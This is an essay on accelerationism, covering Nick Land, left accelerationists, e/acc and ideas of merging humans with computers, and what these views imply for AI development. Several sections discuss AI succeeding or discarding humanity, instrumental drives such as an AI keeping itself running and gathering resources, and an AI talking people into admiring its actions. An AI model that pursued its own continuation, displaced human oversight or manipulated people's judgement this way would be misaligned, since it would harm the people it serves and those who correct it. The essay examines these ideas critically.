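# Accelerationism and the Merging of Humans and Computers: What It Implies for AI Development

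## What is accelerationism, and what would it mean for humans and computers to merge?

Accelerationism is a family of views that technological and economic change should be intensified, or that nobody can restrain it. The word reached a general readership on 11 May 2017, when the journalist Andy Beckett described the movement in the Guardian. Accelerationists, he wrote, want computer technology and the most aggressive, global kind of capitalism "massively sped up and intensified", either because they believe this is the best course for humanity or because they believe there is no other. They favour automation and "the further merging of the digital and the human", and often deregulation and a much smaller state. They think people should stop imagining that they can control economic and technological progress, and they often value upheaval for its own sake.

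Evans (2025), in *Accelerationism, AI and Dark MAGA*, quotes Beckett's passage in full as a good definition. Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023), a blogger's history of the movement, also quotes it in full but objects that Beckett combined several disputes within the movement into one position. The objection is fair, because Beckett was summarising for newspaper readers the views of people who disagree about nearly everything, and his sentences fit some of them much better than others. He put "often" before deregulation and upheaval but not before merging, so a reader would naturally assume that all accelerationists want humans and computers to merge. Some do want this, or at least expect it, but for others it is a side issue.

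### Where the word comes from

Benjamin Noys, a professor of critical theory at the University of Chichester, popularized the term "accelerationism" in his 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*. He used it to criticize French philosophers of the 1970s who had lived through the failed uprising of May 1968 and concluded that capitalism's own forces, if pushed hard enough, would tip it into crisis. The passage usually quoted comes from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), in which Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari ask whether the revolutionary path is to withdraw from the world market or "to go still further" along with it and, borrowing a phrase from Nietzsche, "accelerate the process". Shaviro (2015), in *No Speed Limit*, points out that later readers have stretched these lines well past their purpose. Deleuze and Guattari were answering Samir Amin, an economist who had urged developing countries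 to leave the world market, and were not recommending faster markets for their own sake.

Sources differ slightly on who coined the word "accelerationism." *Accelerated Times?*, a University of Chichester case study written for a national research assessment, says that Noys did. Beckett wrote that Noys "borrowed" it, and the noun appears in Roger Zelazny's 1967 novel *Lord of Light*. Xenogothic traces it to a circle of bloggers in the late 2000s, and the case study acknowledges that their debates informed Noys's definition.

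The same case study describes accelerationism as a wish to escape insecure work "by integrating humans with technology". Merging is central to that description, which comes from a critic's own university, and it also appears in the one by Beckett, a reporter. Writers closer to the movement tend to leave it out. Shaviro defines accelerationism as the argument that "the only way out is the way through", meaning that people can get beyond capitalism only by following it to its furthest consequences. The cultural critic Mark Fisher, in a 2013 essay that Xenogothic quotes, held that capitalism gives rise to certain desires and processes that it cannot contain, and that accelerationists want to speed up these rather than capitalism in general.

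Fisher was trying to correct the common view that accelerationists hope to make everything worse until the system collapses. Pete Wolfendale, another writer from the blogs, overstated the point when he replied to one such account that "this is not a position that anyone has ever held". Shaviro himself writes of the hope that worsening present conditions will finally make them explode, and Noys had found much the same hope in the French texts.

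### Land, the left and e/acc

*A Marxist heresy?* (Cunningham, 2015) divides the history of accelerationism into waves: the French writers of the 1970s, a British group in the 1990s, and a left-wing revival in the 2010s. The British group, the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, was an unofficial body at the University of Warwick that mixed French theory with cyberpunk fiction and rave music. Its dominant figure, the philosopher Nick Land, treats markets and technology as a single self-reinforcing process, technocapital. He expects this process to absorb human beings and then outlast them, and he does not mean this as a warning. He later moved to Shanghai and adopted openly anti-democratic politics, and several of his former students now keep their distance from him.

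In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams adopted the word "accelerationism", which Noys had used as a criticism, for a left-wing politics. Their *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* argues that the left should take over the technology capitalism has built and use it for common ends, rather than smash it or retreat from it into small local communities. Beckett's description fits them badly, because they call for planning, economic modelling and "maximal mastery" over society and its environment. This is close to the opposite of deregulation and of the belief that nobody can control progress. Joining bodies to machines is not their main concern, although they do remark that nobody yet knows "what a modern technosocial body can do".

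Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, began online in 2022. Although this was five years after Beckett's article, parts of his description fit e/acc better than they fit the people he was describing. Its supporters want AI and energy use to grow as fast and with as few restrictions as possible. Evans names Guillaume Verdon, a former Google engineer who posts as "Beff Jezos", and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as its prominent figures. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, writes that fewer people now claim the label in debates, and that what remains of the movement, especially on the left, has taken more sober forms. He finds the word still used by the violent far right and, with e/acc, at the upper levels of the corporate world, and he takes both as signs of how persistent right-wing accelerationism is.

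White supremacists, including the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, also use the word "accelerationism" for a strategy of provoking social collapse through violence. That strategy is unrelated to the merging of humans and computers.

### Forms of merging

"Merging" is an even looser term than "accelerationism." In this report, it means any closer joining of human minds with computing systems. People who use the word may mean anything from habitual computer use to the end of the biological body.

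The loosest form of merging is reliance. Someone navigates with a phone, no longer memorizes telephone numbers, and asks a chatbot to draft an awkward letter to the landlord. Machines now do some of the work that person's memory and judgement used to do. But the machines remain outside the body, and their owner can stop using them, even if banks, employers and friends make that inconvenient.

Pairing a person with an AI system is a more definite idea, because it involves a task and a division of labour. For example, a doctor reads a scan while software marks the regions that look suspicious, and the doctor makes the diagnosis. Researchers can measure whether the doctor and the software together do better than either does alone. The pairing requires no surgery and may last only for a single shift.

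Implants physically join people and computers. A familiar example is the cochlear implant, which turns sound into electrical signals and delivers them to a deaf person's auditory nerve. A brain-computer interface (BCI) links the brain itself to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. Some BCIs sit on the scalp, but the ones that enthusiasts for merging usually have in mind require surgery. A person with an implant is still a living human with a working brain, and the implant adds a channel to it. Engineers and surgeons will have to determine how much information such a channel can carry, and whether it can improve a healthy person's abilities as well as restore lost functions. The fact that people already carry phones is not evidence on either question.

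Uploading, also called whole brain emulation, would mean copying the working structure of a brain into software that then runs as a mind. Nobody has done it. The nearest everyday comparison is transferring photographs, messages and settings from an old phone to a new one. It hardly matters whether a phone's contents have moved or now exist in two places, but for a person that difference matters a great deal.

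The forms of merger differ in what they require, in how easily a person can back out, and in how much of the person is left doing the thinking. Someone can consistently accept depending on a phone and refuse to be uploaded. These differences are easy to overlook, as when a speaker calls people's existing dependence on phones a merger and then treats implants or uploads as more of the same.

Succession goes further than any of them, with AI systems replacing humans as the leading form of intelligence. In the clearest case, which is what Land's forecast amounts to, no human part remains. Alex Williams writes in e-flux, an online journal of art and theory, that in Land's account of the growth of a planetary intelligence, the human can eventually be "discarded as mere drag".

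Succession is the opposite of merging in one respect, since a merger needs two parties, but the line between them can blur. If a person and a machine think jointly and the machine's share of the thinking grows every year, the human contribution could shrink to a formality and then to nothing, without any particular day marking the change. Most people would care very much whether human consciousness survived or was replaced, but writers blur the line too. Noys says the aim of e/acc is to spread human consciousness through the universe, then adds in brackets "or whatever replaces that consciousness".

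### Transhumanism

Many people who look forward to implants and uploading call themselves transhumanists rather than accelerationists. Transhumanism is the view that people may, and probably should, use technology to overcome biological constraints such as ageing, disease, and limited memory and intelligence. It concerns what should become of people, while accelerationism concerns a process and its pace. A transhumanist can therefore want research to go slowly so that the treatments are safe, and an accelerationist can have no interest in improving people.

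Land is the plainest example of the latter. Evans quotes him as having no interest in human liberation, only in "liberation of the means of production". Evans finds that Land's views have much in common with Extropianism, a Californian form of transhumanism that also dates from the early 1990s. Both combine a libertarian enthusiasm for markets and new machines with the expectation of a sudden leap beyond the human. But Evans thinks their motives differ. Transhumanists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil admire intelligence and consciousness and want more of both, whereas Land seems to him to dislike the human condition and want to be rid of it. Evans presents this as his own impression, and it concerns temperament as much as doctrine. He also notes that some Californians see AI as humanity's rightful heir, so transhumanists do not always want humanity to continue.

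### Three claims, and two questions about AI

People in this debate often combine a forecast that humans and computers will merge, a judgement that merging would be good, and a recommendation that developers should therefore build AI faster. Beckett's summary also combines these closely. The accelerationists he describes want to speed things up for very different reasons. Some think humanity will be better off, and others see no other course.

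A forecast that something will happen cannot establish the judgement that it is good. A country's population may be certain to grow older without anyone thinking this an improvement. The forecast also gives weak support to the recommendation to speed the process up, because a process that nothing can stop needs no help. Land has seen this more clearly than most of his admirers. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he describes the capacity of societies to make decisions as collapsing, so that "events increasingly just happen". Xenogothic records that his advice to readers in 2013 was "Do nothing." Because e/acc campaigns against regulation, it must suppose that regulation could slow AI down, and to that extent it does not believe in inevitability. A milder forecast is that merging will come sooner or later but people can still affect the date. This may well be true, but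 it does not settle what the right date is.

Even if merging human minds with computers would be very good, that is a reason to speed up AI only if faster AI would lead to a merger worth having. This is a claim about how technologies depend on one another, and someone who wants to merge with a machine could reject it and call for AI to be slowed down, as some advocates of merging do.

The recommendation to go "faster" also concerns only the speed of AI development, meaning how soon systems of a given ability arrive. It doesn't specify the direction, meaning which systems people build. Two companies could spend the same money at the same pace and still take medicine in different directions, one by building software that helps doctors read scans and the other by building software that reads scans without a doctor.

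Accelerationists have argued among themselves about whether speed is enough. In his e-flux piece, Williams faults Land for a "hypnotizing belief" that speed alone would bring the world to a technological transformation. He and Srnicek want an acceleration that is also "navigational", one that people steer. Cunningham replies that "'speeding up' and 'steering' should not be confused", and observes that the important word in Srnicek and Williams's proposals is "repurposing". People could repurpose existing technology for common ends quickly or slowly, so a programme for doing so implies very little about pace. Srnicek and Williams have a small defence, since in physics a change of direction counts as acceleration even at a steady speed, but Cunningham's argument is stronger.

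Speed and direction are still not wholly independent, and Land makes a good point about this that does not depend on his fatalism. "Thinking takes time," he writes, and the time for thinking about acceleration is running out. If change comes faster than governments, companies and voters can deliberate, in practice nobody chooses the direction, and whatever is quickest to build gets built. Land thinks this is already happening. Someone who thinks there is still time to choose could agree that speed can remove the choice, and see that as a reason to go more slowly.

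## Why did Nick Land expect machines to absorb and outlast the human?

Land believes that capitalism is already an artificial intelligence in the early stages of assembling itself, and that humans are the material it has had to start with. In this view, according to *The Ecstasy of Acceleration* (Tuomas, 2022), capital is an intelligence "alien to humanity". Land has held this view since the early 1990s. He drew some of it from science fiction, especially the *Terminator* films, and much of the rest from philosophers who had described people as parts of machines. Those philosophers still hoped that something good for people would come of it, a hope Land rejected.

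### Marx, *Anti-Oedipus* and Lyotard

In the passage of his 1857–58 notebooks now known as the "Fragment on Machines", Karl Marx compared the craftsman, who decides how the chisel moves, with the factory worker, who has to keep pace with the machinery. Factory workers feed the machines, watch them and clear their jams, serving as the "conscious linkages" of an automatic system. The skill they used to have is now built into the equipment. Marx thought that workers could one day take over this system and use the time it saved. Land also expected people to become parts of such a system, but he didn't expect them to take it over.

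In his 2017 introduction to accelerationism, Land quotes an 1848 speech in which Marx said he would vote for free trade because it breaks up old nationalities, sets workers and owners against each other and so "hastens the social revolution". Land concludes that there is no difference between destroying capitalism and intensifying it. Marx, however, saw a difference, since he wanted to speed up capitalism to reach something else.

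Deleuze and Guattari's *Anti-Oedipus* gave Land a way to put people and machines in the same category. The book treats desire as machinery that produces things by connecting to other machinery, as an infant's mouth connects to a breast, whereas psychoanalysts usually treated it as a wish for something missing. On this account, a person is a temporary assembly of such connections, and some of the parts could in principle be made of metal.

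Deleuze and Guattari also supplied the term "deterritorialization", which means loosening whatever holds people and things in place. A villager's lord, parish and strip of land determine what she does all year, but her life is much less fixed once she moves to a city to sell her labour. They thought capitalism loosens such bonds on a huge scale and then ties people down again. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, the philosopher Vincent Lê quoted them to Land on this point: "everything returns or recurs: states, nations, families." Land answered that he didn't care what Deleuze and Guattari had wanted and that they had "absolutely zero authority" over him.

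Land had once taken the other half of Deleuze and Guattari's analysis seriously. In their introduction to *Fanged Noumena* (2011), the collection of Land's essays they edited, Maya B. Kronic (then publishing as Robin Mackay) and Ray Brassier show that his earliest work describes capitalism as a compromise that sets trade and migration going and then confines people within the family and the nation. He later decided that this confinement was a leftover that capitalism would clear away. Deleuze and Guattari warned against tearing up the existing order too suddenly in *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980), the sequel to *Anti-Oedipus*, but Land treated the warning as a loss of nerve.

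Jean-François Lyotard suggested that people enjoy what capitalism does to them. In *Libidinal Economy* (1974), he claimed that nineteenth-century industrial workers had taken a kind of pleasure in the ruin of their old bodies and identities. That is an ugly claim about people who went into the mines to avoid starving, and Lyotard later called the book evil. According to e-flux, Noys named it alongside *Anti-Oedipus* when he defined accelerationism. Lyotard matters for Land's forecast because people don't have to be forced to build a machine that runs on what they enjoy.

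### Sadie Plant and the Warwick unit

Land founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit in 1995 with Sadie Plant, a Warwick colleague who wrote on feminism and technology. Its members used cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, to explain far more than engineering. According to a New Yorker report that Kritik Bakış republished as *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), they saw computing as the system underlying genetics, markets and thermodynamics.

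Plant's own account, set out most fully in *Zeros + Ones* (1997), starts from women's work. Women wove cloth, connected telephone calls and typed other people's letters, and Ada Lovelace wrote about programming before computers existed. Men had treated both women and machines as instruments for carrying out somebody else's purposes. But instruments that connect with one another can form networks their owners do not control, and Plant thought that women's independence and the growing autonomy of machines were part of the same development.

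Women had a similar role in Land's first essays. Kronic and Brassier's introduction to Land describes his hope that a militant, even violent feminism would break up the nation-state and the patriarchal family by pushing further the forces that capitalism had partly released. By the mid-1990s he had given that role to capital itself. No humans benefit in his account, whereas some do in Plant's.

### The argument, step by step

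Land published his argument in pieces over more than twenty years and rarely stated his premises. The argument has five steps when put in order.

1. Markets and technology speed each other up. A thermostat works by negative feedback: it turns the heating off when a room gets too warm, so the temperature stays where it was. A microphone too close to its own loudspeaker gives positive feedback, in which each pass round the circuit makes the sound louder. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, valued stability and feared the runaway. Plant and Land, in "Cyberpositive" (1994), sided with the runaway. A mill owner with a better loom sells cheaper cloth, wins more customers and can afford the next loom. Commerce and industry, as Land later put it, "mutually excite each other".

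2. Competition turns the means into the end. The mill owner may have wanted a country house, but a rival who does without one and buys more looms will undersell him. Lê states the principle more clearly than Land does: firms that want to survive must put most of their profit back into production, until improving production becomes an end in itself. Land told him that he agreed with a huge amount of this. His own essay on the subject, "Teleoplexy" (2014), takes its title from a word he made up for purpose that has folded back on itself in this way.

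3. The process favours intelligence. Whatever predicts, calculates or coordinates better makes money, so firms pay for it. In "Meltdown", a talk of 1994, Land spoke of a time when "markets learn to manufacture intelligence". He also thinks that a market is already intelligent in a way. He admires the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices pool knowledge no planner could collect. For Land, then, building AI is capitalism's way of getting better at what it already does.

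4. People are the parts that lie to hand. An intelligence that does not yet exist has no hands or factories of its own. Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land*, a profile based on an interview in autumn 2025, quotes the best-known sentence of "Machinic Desire" (1993), in which the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that must build itself "entirely from its enemy's resources". Humanity is the enemy, and the resources include its labour, curiosity and greed. Nobody has to intend the result. The engineer wants a salary and the customer wants a better phone.

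5. A part goes when something cheaper can replace it. Once machines can do the designing, trading and deciding, a human in the circuit is a delay. Land calls mankind the "temporary host" of the process, and he told the audience of "Meltdown" that "nothing human makes it out of the near future".

Merging comes in the middle of this sequence. While machines still need human brains, it is useful to join the two as closely as possible, and Land's essays of the 1990s are full of implants and cyborgs. McKenzie Wark, in Verso Books' *On Nick Land*, quotes him complaining that Georges Bataille, a French writer on excess and death, lost his nerve just as things began to escalate. "When the implants go in things will be different," Land added. He expected the boundary between human and machine to disappear. Triple Ampersand's *Beyond Nano-Monadology* (2019) quotes a passage in which he wrote that molecule-sized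 machines would make it impossible to separate nature from culture or hardware from software.

But nothing in the argument implies that the merged creature would stay half human and half machine. The competition that rewarded the merger continues afterwards and acts on each part separately. If the biological part thinks slowly and needs eight hours' sleep, a version with less of it will do better. Anyone who hopes to merge with machines and stay merged therefore has to explain what would stop the process at that point.

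The phrase "an invasion from the future" has a sensible economic reading. Investors put money into AI today because they expect profits in ten years, so an imagined machine helps to build an actual one. Land calls a fiction that makes itself real "hyperstition", but he also means something more literal. In *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, which the Spectator published in October 2025, he told Sobchak that the ghostly "lemurs" in the Warwick unit's writings are not metaphors and that "time-traveling AIs from the future" is roughly the idea. In support he offered a story about graduate students who made up a religion, performed its rituals and began to notice unsettling coincidences. The students' suggestibility could explain this, and the economic argument depends on neither the story nor time travel.

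### Why Land welcomes it

Many people have feared that machines would replace humanity, and Land is unusual in not objecting. Lê, a sympathetic reader who wrote *Unknown Lands* (2025), a book on Land's philosophy, offers an explanation in an Aeon essay of June 2026, which QOSHE republished as *The no-human future* (2026). He finds throughout Land's career a desire to attack human narcissism, the habit of supposing that reality revolves around us.

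Land was attacking Immanuel Kant, who argued that the mind gives experience its form, so people can know things only as they appear to humans and never as they are in themselves. Land saw this as a defensive wall and wanted a kind of thinking that would get past it. According to Lê, he looked to a revolution against capitalism around 1988, but by 1993 he had concluded that capitalism's own inventions would achieve this better. He thought an artificial superintelligence would show people the limits of their minds more effectively than any philosopher could. Kronic and Brassier had made a similar point in introducing Land, writing that he believed technology and markets had automated the criticism of inherited belief, which used to be the work of philosophers.

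Lê's reading makes good sense of Land's apparent jump from the revolutionary left to the capitalist right, but it fits his recent views less well. Someone who regards every human attachment as vanity has no obvious reason to care who lives in England, yet Land told Sobchak that mass immigration alarms him because he likes liberalism, which depends on trust and "procedural respect".

### Can any level of intelligence go with any goal?

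If people could give a very capable machine any aim they liked, they could have it look after them and avoid the ending Land expected. Most researchers who worry about AI think this is possible in principle but very hard in practice. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of the idea that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He named it the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and goals as independent, like perpendicular axes on a graph. His usual example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips.

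Land rejected the orthogonality thesis in two blog posts, "Against Orthogonality" and "Will-to-Think". The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had pointed out, and Bostrom accepts, that a machine with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running, gather resources and make itself smarter, since all of these help with the goal. Land starts from this point but takes these supposed means to be the real aims. He adds that an intelligence devoted wholly to improving itself will beat one that spends some of its effort on another goal, such as making paperclips, and that a mind able to rethink everything can rethink its goals. *Book Review Xenosystems*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Land's collected posts, explains the "Will-to-Think" as a drive to reflect on and cultivate oneself, including one's values. Land sees the alternative as deliberate stupidity, which would probably lose a fight against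 a mind with that drive.

The usual reply is that a mind's competence does not determine its aims. A mind that can examine its goals still has to judge them by what it already cares about. If a devoted father were offered a pill that would make him far better at mathematics but indifferent to his children, he would refuse it because he understands what it would do.

Land's point about competition is better, but it proves less than he thinks. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips could respond to a dangerous rival by spending its first thousand years on self-improvement and making the paperclips afterwards. While the contest lasts, it behaves as Land's pure intelligence would. Selection also doesn't always produce beings that want what it rewarded, since humans invented contraception even though evolution favoured those who had more surviving children.

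Land's worry still has some merit. Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, while Land's argument is about which ones would win, so they could both be right. Suppose that several companies each have an AI system that puts human welfare first, and that this makes the systems slightly slower or more expensive. If customers and investors always choose the cheapest system, the humane ones may disappear even though nothing about intelligence required it. The strength of this pressure depends on how fiercely companies and governments compete, which can't be worked out by thinking about the nature of minds.

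### Does positive feedback have no limit?

Whether a process that feeds itself runs away for good depends on the form of the feedback, though Land often writes as though it must. If something grows in proportion to its size, so that dx/dt = kx, it doubles at regular intervals but never becomes infinite at any date. For a true singularity, in which growth reaches infinity in a finite time, the percentage growth rate must rise as the thing gets bigger. With dx/dt = kx², for instance, x reaches infinity at the time 1/(kx₀), where x₀ is the starting size. If there is a ceiling K, then dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K), and growth levels off. These curves can be hard to tell apart in their early stages, so a few decades of rapid growth are poor evidence about which one the world is on.

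The processes Land uses as illustrations have limits. A howling loudspeaker gets as loud as its amplifier allows and stays there. He also compares modernity to a hydrogen bomb, in which one explosion sets off another, but a bomb's chain reaction stops almost at once because the blast scatters the fuel.

Land could fairly answer that his argument does not require machine intelligence to grow without limit. If its ceiling is well above the human level, people could become superfluous long before growth stops. But his claim would then depend on whether AI overtakes people in every useful task and how soon. Those are questions about particular technologies, and Land's record on dates is poor. According to Compact, he told the Guardian in 1995 to expect "a really big upheaval" the following year, and the Warwick unit later had similar hopes for the millennium bug. Kronic and Brassier's introduction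 to Land mentions a circuit in his writings that reaches infinite density in 2012.

The step from machines using people to machines discarding them is also less secure than it seems. Organisms do not always discard what they absorb. The mitochondria that power human cells descend from bacteria that another cell took in well over a billion years ago, and they remain because replacing them would have done more harm than good. Machines may still discard people, but this does not follow from people being components. Land would need to show that keeping humans will always be worse for the machines than replacing them.

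Land made a larger concession in a recent conversation with Lê, saying that capitalism is an "anomalous breakout phenomenon" that societies are normally good at preventing. He said China was "stupendously good" at this for centuries. Capitalism started in northern Italy because rival city-states could not agree to suppress it, and an engineer turned away by one city could sell his inventions to the next. Lê holds that every creature with goals is already capitalist in a broad sense, so politics can speed up or slow down the process but never escape it. Land called it "in some sense deluded" to treat the outcome as guaranteed, though he later agreed with Lê that politics is a matter of speed.

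If Land is right about Italy and China, the feedback between markets and machines runs only under certain political conditions, and people have removed those conditions before. Whether they could do so again with AI is a practical question about the present, and Land's philosophy cannot rule out that they could.

### Is capital an agent?

Land writes of capital as something that escapes, invades and assembles itself. This can be useful as shorthand. When biologists say that a virus "wants" to spread, they are describing which viruses leave more copies. Similarly, "capital wants to automate" can mean that firms that automate often undersell firms that don't. The shorthand also captures an overall effect that a list of individual motives would miss, since everyone involved may regret the combined result of their actions.

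Once we can explain what capital does through people's decisions and the competition between them, calling capital an agent adds nothing to the explanation. Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian economist whom Land greatly admires, would have rejected the idea. Lê reports that Mises accepted that markets have an order nobody designed, but insisted that this order always comes from the conscious decisions of individual people. Land hasn't identified anything capital does that these decisions and the competition between people can't explain, which he would need to do to improve on Mises.

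Land's definitions make it harder to test his claim that capital drives acceleration. He writes that anything able to keep feeding social acceleration "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". In 2013 he borrowed the name "the Cathedral" from the blogger Curtis Yarvin for the universities, media and officials who, in Yarvin's view, really govern. Compact quotes Land as saying that whatever would be needed to prevent a runaway of technology and commerce, "the Cathedral is what it will be". If whatever speeds things up counts as capital and whatever slows them down counts as its enemy, no event could show that capital was not behind the acceleration.

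Shuja Haider makes a different objection in *The Darkness at the End of the Tunnel* (Viewpoint Magazine, 2017). He describes a Google program that found eyes and dogs in every picture because its programmers had trained it to recognise human faces and tell one kind of pet from another. Haider concludes that the desires of a machine's makers always enter into its supposedly independent development. One program cannot show that this will be true of every future system. It does count against Land's assumption that technology becomes less human as it becomes more capable, because what the program found depended on what people had chosen to train it on.

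### Who is supposed to accelerate?

Brassier, Land's former student and later his editor, argued at a 2010 symposium on accelerationism at Goldsmiths in London that Land's position defeats itself. Land calls for the process to intensify, but he also treats the human subject, the "I" who thinks and chooses, as an illusion that the process will dissolve. His call is empty if there is nobody who can choose to answer it. And if the process kills everyone who could experience it, nobody is left for whom anything has intensified. Brassier also warned that people who give up having a strategy of their own end up serving someone else's.

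Land can reply that he was never giving advice. When Lê said that Land dismisses the question of whether he is personally in favour of all this, he replied, "Totally." Yet in the same conversation he said of some communists who recommend acceleration for their own reasons, "then I'm your brother", which implies that people can take sides. He told Sobchak that people cannot command the process and that the only agency left to them is "alignment", by which he means listening to what is happening and cooperating with it. AI researchers use the word for the reverse, getting machines to follow human intentions. Land's version still leaves people a choice, because a person who can cooperate can also refuse.

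Land seems to know that his position is unfinished. In an exchange with Lê, he compared it to that of John Calvin's followers, who believed that God had settled everything in advance and still told people how to live. Land said that Calvinism never resolved this conflict and that the question of agency "cannot be abandoned". This does not answer Brassier's objection.

Brassier's practical warning has held up. In 2017 he told Beckett that Land had gone from arguing that politics was dead to "completely old-fashioned, standard reactionary stuff". Land had expected an impersonal force to remove governments, but by then he had spent several years writing on behalf of one political faction.

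### What Land has said about current AI

Chatbots have given Land a much larger audience, and effective accelerationists have borrowed some of his vocabulary. He told Compact that today's AI is "a sort of eschatological moment of triumphant liberal technology", meaning that it fulfils a long history of letting order arise from below. In "Meltdown" he had preferred neural networks, which learn from examples, to the rule-based programs that many researchers then favoured. He said of the large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that "you train it, rather than being able to program it", and that "no one knows what's going on" inside one.

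Land deserves credit for that preference, which looked much less safe in 1994 than it does now. His description of the result as decentralised is only half right. A language model has no central rule-book that determines what comes next, but a small number of companies train the leading models in enormous data centres and choose what behaviour to reward. Land had predicted that companies and societies would become less hierarchical along with computers, but in the AI industry control over computing has stayed concentrated even as the computing itself has become more distributed.

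The new systems have also made Land more optimistic. He told Lê that he and other neoreactionaries, the anti-democratic bloggers of the 2010s, had despaired because they believed politics was destroying capitalism. That despair now looks a little overstated to him: "Okay, we now have LLMs." After Lê described capitalism as an artificial intelligence that communism, fascism and social democracy had each tried to make friendly, Land said that AI safety and anti-capitalism are at least "strongly analogous, if not exactly the same thing". The comparison follows if capital is an AI. Without that premise, a law requiring a company to test its chatbot has very little in common with abolishing private property.

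On other matters Land is less triumphant. He told Compact that Donald Trump's return to office sent him "back to the drawing board", and he claimed no "prophetic vindication" from it. He told Sobchak that institutions are breaking down: "The acceleration isn't progress. It's a kind of entropy with speed attached." He noted that even cautious people were then talking about artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what a human mind can, arriving in 2027.

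Early in 2026, Land visited San Francisco, where about a hundred people, many of them from AI companies, attended a party in his honour, according to the New Yorker's account, carried in Kritik Bakış. He had been particularly taken with an executive at a hedge fund where AI makes the trades, who was working hard to automate his own job. On stage with Yarvin, Land was less enthusiastic, saying that "muddling through is the world that we are now living in". Later, the musician Grimes asked him what would happen when AI systems improve themselves and people can no longer take part. She asked whether anyone could direct them towards human ends, or whether they would eat the universe. She said she felt an urge "to make it stop and see beauty more".

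Land replied that AI would persuade Grimes that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful". Perhaps it could, since researchers have already found AI systems to be very persuasive, and a superintelligence would presumably be more so. But if a machine can talk people into admiring whatever it does, their admiration is no evidence that it did anything good, and Grimes had asked while she could still judge for herself.

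## Can the merging of people and machines serve human freedom?

Left accelerationists think the merging of people and machines can serve human freedom if people take control of the machines away from the companies that own them. They agree with Land that capitalism has transformed the world, but they deny that it will ever free people from its own rules. Three texts published between 2013 and 2015 set out this position, each with a different kind of merging in mind. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams wrote mostly about automation and who benefits from it. The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani asked whether reasoning needs a human body. The collective Laboria Cuboniks wrote about hormones, reproduction and gender.

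### Freedom as something people build

Srnicek and Williams wrote the *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013) for a small art book and expected about ten readers. A friend posted it online and it went viral, as Srnicek recalled a decade later in a podcast interview, The Blockchain Socialist's *What is Left Accelerationism and Post-Work?*

"#Accelerate: Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics" faults Nick Land for trusting in speed alone. It argues that change is fast under capitalism, but only within fixed limits, since firms have to make a profit and most people have to sell their time to live. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would eventually work three hours a day. Instead, work spread into the rest of life. Earlier generations had expected space travel, but people got "marginally better consumer gadgetry".

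On the podcast, Srnicek restored the half of Deleuze and Guattari's analysis that Land had dropped, in which capitalism ties people down again. He said that markets cut peasants off from the means of feeding themselves, and that the need to earn a wage holds the system together.

He and Williams therefore want to keep the technology and change the rules around it. Their model is Project Cybersyn, a Chilean attempt in the early 1970s to help run the economy with computers and economic models. They blame its failure on the political and technical limits of the time. They want technology to develop faster, but they don't expect this to free anyone by itself. They write that technology is "never sufficient without socio-political action".

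The practical programme came two years later, when Srnicek and Williams published *Inventing the Future* (2015). A hostile review, Viewpoint Magazine's *The Future Has Already Happened*, lists its four demands: full automation of production, a shorter working week or none, a basic income for everyone, and a weaker work ethic. The demands depend on one another. People who lose their jobs to automation need a basic income to replace their pay, and even with a basic income, someone would still have to do the unpleasant jobs unless they were automated. A company that replaces its call-centre staff with a chatbot begins to meet only the first demand.

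The demands rest on what Srnicek and Williams call "synthetic freedom", which people have to build out of money, institutions and technology. They contrast it with negative freedom, which means that nobody interferes with you, and argue that a right is worthless without the means to use it. Anyone may run for office or turn down a job, but most people can't afford to do either. "Worthless" goes too far, since the bare right to quit is a large part of what separates a badly paid employee from a slave. But they are right that the employee would be freer with some savings.

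If freedom is the capacity to do things, it can extend beyond the body. Srnicek told the podcast that technologies augment freedom, which is not "contained within us". In an October 2017 interview, which Gureev (2018) published as *Beyond Endless Winter*, he described the original aim as a "post-human and post-capitalist vision of the future". He also denied that anyone has an authentic self to protect, and said that people are always working out what being human means.

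This view permits merging without requiring it. The test for a wheelchair, a library card or a brain implant would be whether it lets people do more of what they want to do. Srnicek adds that the gain must be open to everybody. An implant that only the rich could buy would fail, and so would one that doubled a clerk's output while her employer kept the proceeds.

### Negarestani's argument

Like Land, Negarestani does not expect the human to last in its present form, but he thinks humanists should want it to change. His argument depends on what he means by "human".

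Negarestani (2014), in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I*, separates sentience, the capacity to sense and respond, from sapience, the capacity to act on reasons. A dog that smells smoke may bark and run. A person can also say that there is a fire, answer someone who doubts it, and withdraw the claim after finding that the smoke came from burnt toast. Following the American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, Negarestani calls this practice "the game of giving and asking for reasons". No outside judge oversees it, so the participants have to correct one another. Negarestani defines being human as being able to take part in this practice.

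He then argues that anyone who makes a claim also commits herself to what follows from it, including consequences she hasn't noticed. The men who declared in 1776 that all men are created equal did not intend to abolish slavery or give women the vote, but later generations could hold the country to those words. Someone who refuses to accept such consequences has begun to give up the original commitment.

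Negarestani argues that if being human means answering to reasons, then people committed to humanity must revise their picture of it whenever there is good reason to. "Revising and constructing human is the very definition of committing to humanity," he writes. He calls this "inhumanism" and presents it as humanism carried through to its consequences.

Negarestani (2014), in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II*, extends the argument to machines. He argues that only reasons can overrule reasons, so any part of the traditional picture of the human is open to revision, including its biology. He also thinks reasoning is an activity that can in principle be broken down into simpler abilities that are not themselves reasoning, much as long division breaks down into steps that need no understanding of division. Something other than a human could then reason. Rational agency is not "necessarily biological",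 and he wonders whether what remains after enough revision would be worth calling human.

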